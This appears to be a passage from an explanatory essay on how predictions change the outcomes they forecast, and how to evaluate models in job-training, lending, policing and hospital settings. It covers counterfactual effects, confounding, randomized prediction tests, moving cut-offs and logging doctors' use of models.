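The ordinary forecasts cannot settle the argument, because training could help a lot or not at all when the risk is 58%. The next two columns show that training the high-risk group prevents the most unemployment, so hawks and doves should agree. Zezulka and Genin similarly estimated from Swiss records that giving priority to high-risk people would do more to narrow the gender gap in job prospects, without raising long-term unemployment overall.

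If training cut the risk in the high-risk group only from 60% to 55%, the two sides would still disagree, but they would know that helping the worst-off group first would leave five more people unemployed than helping the moderate group. They would not learn this from a program that only picks the best hundred candidates for a chosen goal. A caseworker could see that someone was missing from the list, but not whether that person had narrowly missed a place or would gain nothing from training.

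To estimate both columns, the office needs records of similar people with and without training. The records must include everything that influenced both who got a place and who found work. Zezulka and Genin recommend recent methods that combine a model of who gets training with a model of outcomes. These methods can estimate effects for particular kinds of people as well as the average effect, but they also depend on the office having recorded all of those influences.

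Unmeasured causes can make an action that has no effect appear to have a large one. Suppose 100 people look identical in the records, but 50 are highly motivated and have a 40% risk, while the other 50 have an 80% risk. Training doesn't change the risk for either group. If caseworkers give the training places to the motivated people, training will seem to halve the risk.

Spillovers between people cause a different error. Suppose 300 people are looking for work and there are 100 vacancies. Training may help the people who get it, but they take jobs that others would have had. Comparing trained and untrained people shows a benefit, even though 200 people stay unemployed however many people the office trains. Writing a person's outcomes as Y(0) and Y(1) assumes that those outcomes do not depend on whether anyone else is trained.

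Actions that nobody has tried leave no records to learn from. The Pittsburgh data could not show how pneumonia patients would fare at home, because every patient had been in hospital. Zezulka and Genin accept that their approach is usually limited to past actions.

They also assume that reporting a prediction changes which action people choose, but not how well the action works. This is reasonable when a caseworker assigns someone to a course that another person teaches, but less safe when a teacher sees a forecast about a pupil in their own class. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, cite research on the "Pygmalion effect", in which high expectations improve people's performance. A forecast could then change both potential outcomes, Y(0) and Y(1).

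### Matching the remedy to the gap

Retraining suits people who want to predict what will happen if everyone carries on as now, and whose predictions have little influence on events. For example, an insurer estimating next year's pneumonia deaths can retrain on recent records, which are a better guide than old ones if patients or treatments have changed. Similarly, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that retraining converges for AI models that learn partly from text or images generated by earlier models, if the generated data make up a small enough part of the total.

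Anticipating the response is better when a public forecast moves many people at once, readers need an accurate number, and no one gains or loses care because of it. Someone choosing an action for a particular person needs the predicted result of each action, although an ordinary forecast is sometimes enough. For example, rain does not depend on whether anyone takes an umbrella, so people need only the chance of rain to decide whether to take one. Other philosophers have argued for looking for cases like this, because predicting the results of actions is hard. Zezulka and Genin reply with case studies in which choosing people by estimated benefit usually worked better than choosing them by forecast risk.

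A single model may need more than one remedy. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a bank that charges higher interest to customers with a high forecast risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Predicting the risk at each interest rate would address this effect, but not the effect of customers changing their payment habits to look safer, since that alters the model's inputs. Retraining may converge in that case, because the convergence theorem also covers changes in inputs.

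None of these methods corrects a misleading record. A crime model could be stable, and its forecasts could come true every week, even if it described only where officers had been looking. Estimating the result of each patrol would give the number of offences recorded with and without it, but not the number committed. The police would need a measure that does not depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims.

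### Why ordinary records hide a prediction's effect

To choose a remedy, a forecaster has to find out whether the predictions affect the outcomes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show why this is difficult even with unlimited data. A model usually gives the same forecast to everyone with the same inputs, so the records don't show how those people would have fared with a different forecast.

Suppose a bank forecasts a customer's risk of default as 2x, where x is a score based on the customer's debts. The actual risk is x plus half the forecast, which adds up to 2x. The bank's records fit this explanation, but they would fit equally well if the actual risk were 2x and the forecast had no effect. The two explanations give different risks only if the bank changes its model. If it forecasts x instead, the risk falls to 1.5x under the first explanation and stays at 2x under the second.

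The bank must therefore record each forecast, and something other than the inputs must cause forecasts to vary. Random noise is the most reliable source of variation, and some organisations already add it to protect privacy. A cut-off is another source, as in the Wisconsin study. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues add a third possibility, which requires assuming that the true link between debts and default is a straight line. If the model's forecasts follow a curve instead, any matching curve in the outcomes must come from the forecasts.

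They recommend using such estimates for small updates to a model. The further a new model's forecasts are from those in the records, the more the conclusions depend on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data.

### Assigning predictions at random

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a direct test for "outcome performativity", the effect of a prediction about a person on that person's outcome. Researchers randomly assign each person a prediction of yes or no and compare how often the outcome occurs in the two groups. They can run the test before building a model because it needs only random predictions.

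If the outcome occurs in a share a of one group and b of the other, the number of people needed in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

N is about 40 for shares of 40% and 20%, and about 4,600 for shares of 40% and 38%. The formula gives the size at which the average result just reaches statistical significance, so a test of that size would miss a real effect about half the time. To detect it four times out of five, researchers would need about twice as many people.

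Gower-Winter and Krempl found no data set made for studying this effect, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but had no detectable effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect was so small, and clicks so rare, that the test detected it in only about half of random samples of 100,000 from the men's data. The study shows how the test behaves on real records, but placing an item is an action by the website, not a prediction about the customer.

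The test can also miss effects that cancel out. If a prediction raises the risk by 10 points for half of the people and lowers it by 10 points for the rest, the two groups in the test will have the same average risk. In many settings the test would also be unacceptable, because it could mean telling doctors at random that a patient is going to die. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be wrong to use a model at all if its effects are too subtle to detect with an affordable or ethical trial and no other method is available.

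A safer trial uses real predictions and varies who sees them, as the Utah trial did with judges. It measures the effect of showing predictions to those particular users. If they ignore the predictions, the trial will show no effect, even if acting on them would have helped.

### When the cut-off keeps moving

Comparing people on either side of a cut-off removes the need for a trial. The usual method assumes that the model and the cut-off stay the same, but hospitals often update both. Each update may depend on how earlier patients fared, so one patient's treatment can affect whether a later patient is treated.

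*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to this situation. The adapted method calculates the score each patient would have had under other versions of the model and cut-off, then compares patients whose full sets of scores are similar. In one simulation, a heart-disease prevention programme had room for 30% of patients, so its cut-off rose from a 10% risk to about 18%. Referral raised attendance by an estimated 24.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8), and the true effect was 24.7.

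Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues tested the method only on simulated programmes, where they knew how each version of the model worked. To use the method, a hospital would have to keep every old version of its model and every old cut-off.

### What a hospital needs to record

Most hospitals have only their routine records, without a trial or a strict cut-off. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for deciding what hospitals can learn from such records. It separates four stages: whether the doctor took the model's recommendation into account, what the doctor decided, what treatment the patient received, and what happened to the patient.

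Doctors may follow every recommendation the model makes or change some of them, and patients may receive every treatment their doctors choose or miss some of them. These combinations give four ways of using the same model, and each can lead to different outcomes. Yang and colleagues compare all four with care that does not use the model.

The overall compliance rate is not enough to predict the outcome. In one of their examples, the model recommends treatment for everyone, but treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points for half of the patients and does nothing for the rest. Doctors follow 70% of the recommendations overall. If they follow 90% for the patients who benefit and 50% for the others, four fewer patients per hundred have a bad outcome than if the two rates are reversed.

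The framework distinguishes records from before a model was in use, records that show when doctors used it, and records that do not show this. With the third kind, an evaluator can recalculate what the model would have recommended, but cannot tell whether the doctor used the model by comparing that recommendation with the treatment given. The doctor might have chosen the recommended treatment without the model, or might have followed the model's advice until the patient refused the treatment or the hospital was unable to provide it.

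Yang and colleagues therefore recommend logging when doctors use the model, what they intend to do, what treatment the patient gets, and why any of these differ. A log that shows only that a recommendation appeared on the screen is not enough. The framework does not estimate any effects, and even a complete log does not make it fair to compare patients whose doctors used the model with patients whose doctors did not. Doctors may consult a model mainly about puzzling patients, who would do worse than others even without it. If a hospital showed the recommendations for a randomly chosen half of its patients and logged every stage, it could estimate the model's effect. It could also see whether a disappointing result came from bad recommendations, doctors who ignored them, or treatments that never reached the patient.
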